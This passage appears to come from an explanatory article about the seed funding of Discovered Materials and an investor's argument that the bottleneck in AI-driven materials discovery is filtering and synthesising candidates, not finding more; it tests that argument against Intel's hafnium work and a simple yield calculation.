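Mohapatra's argument for investing starts from the same difficulty. In a statement quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Discovered Materials Raises $9 Million Seed Funding*, he said progress in chips is "increasingly constrained by how slowly new materials reach production". He told Fernholz that the bottleneck with candidate materials is "filtering them correctly and synthesizing them", rather than finding more. He is therefore betting on Ramdas's experience and on a laboratory that can quickly test what the agents propose. He also said the founders had already done this with several new materials, which presumably include their thermal interface materials.

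The hafnium case largely supports Mohapatra. If AI had cut Intel's seven years of research to one, the change would still have taken five years, because development took four. A longer list of insulators would have helped much less. But Intel also had to search through many possible gate metals, and good predictions might have helped it avoid some of the failures, so finding and filtering materials are harder to separate than he suggests.

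His argument also fits the company's likely budget. If one candidate in 50 grew as intended, 104 attempts would produce about two good films, compared with about ten if better filtering raised the rate to one in ten. Doubling the number of crystals the agents propose would change neither figure unless the additional crystals included better candidates.
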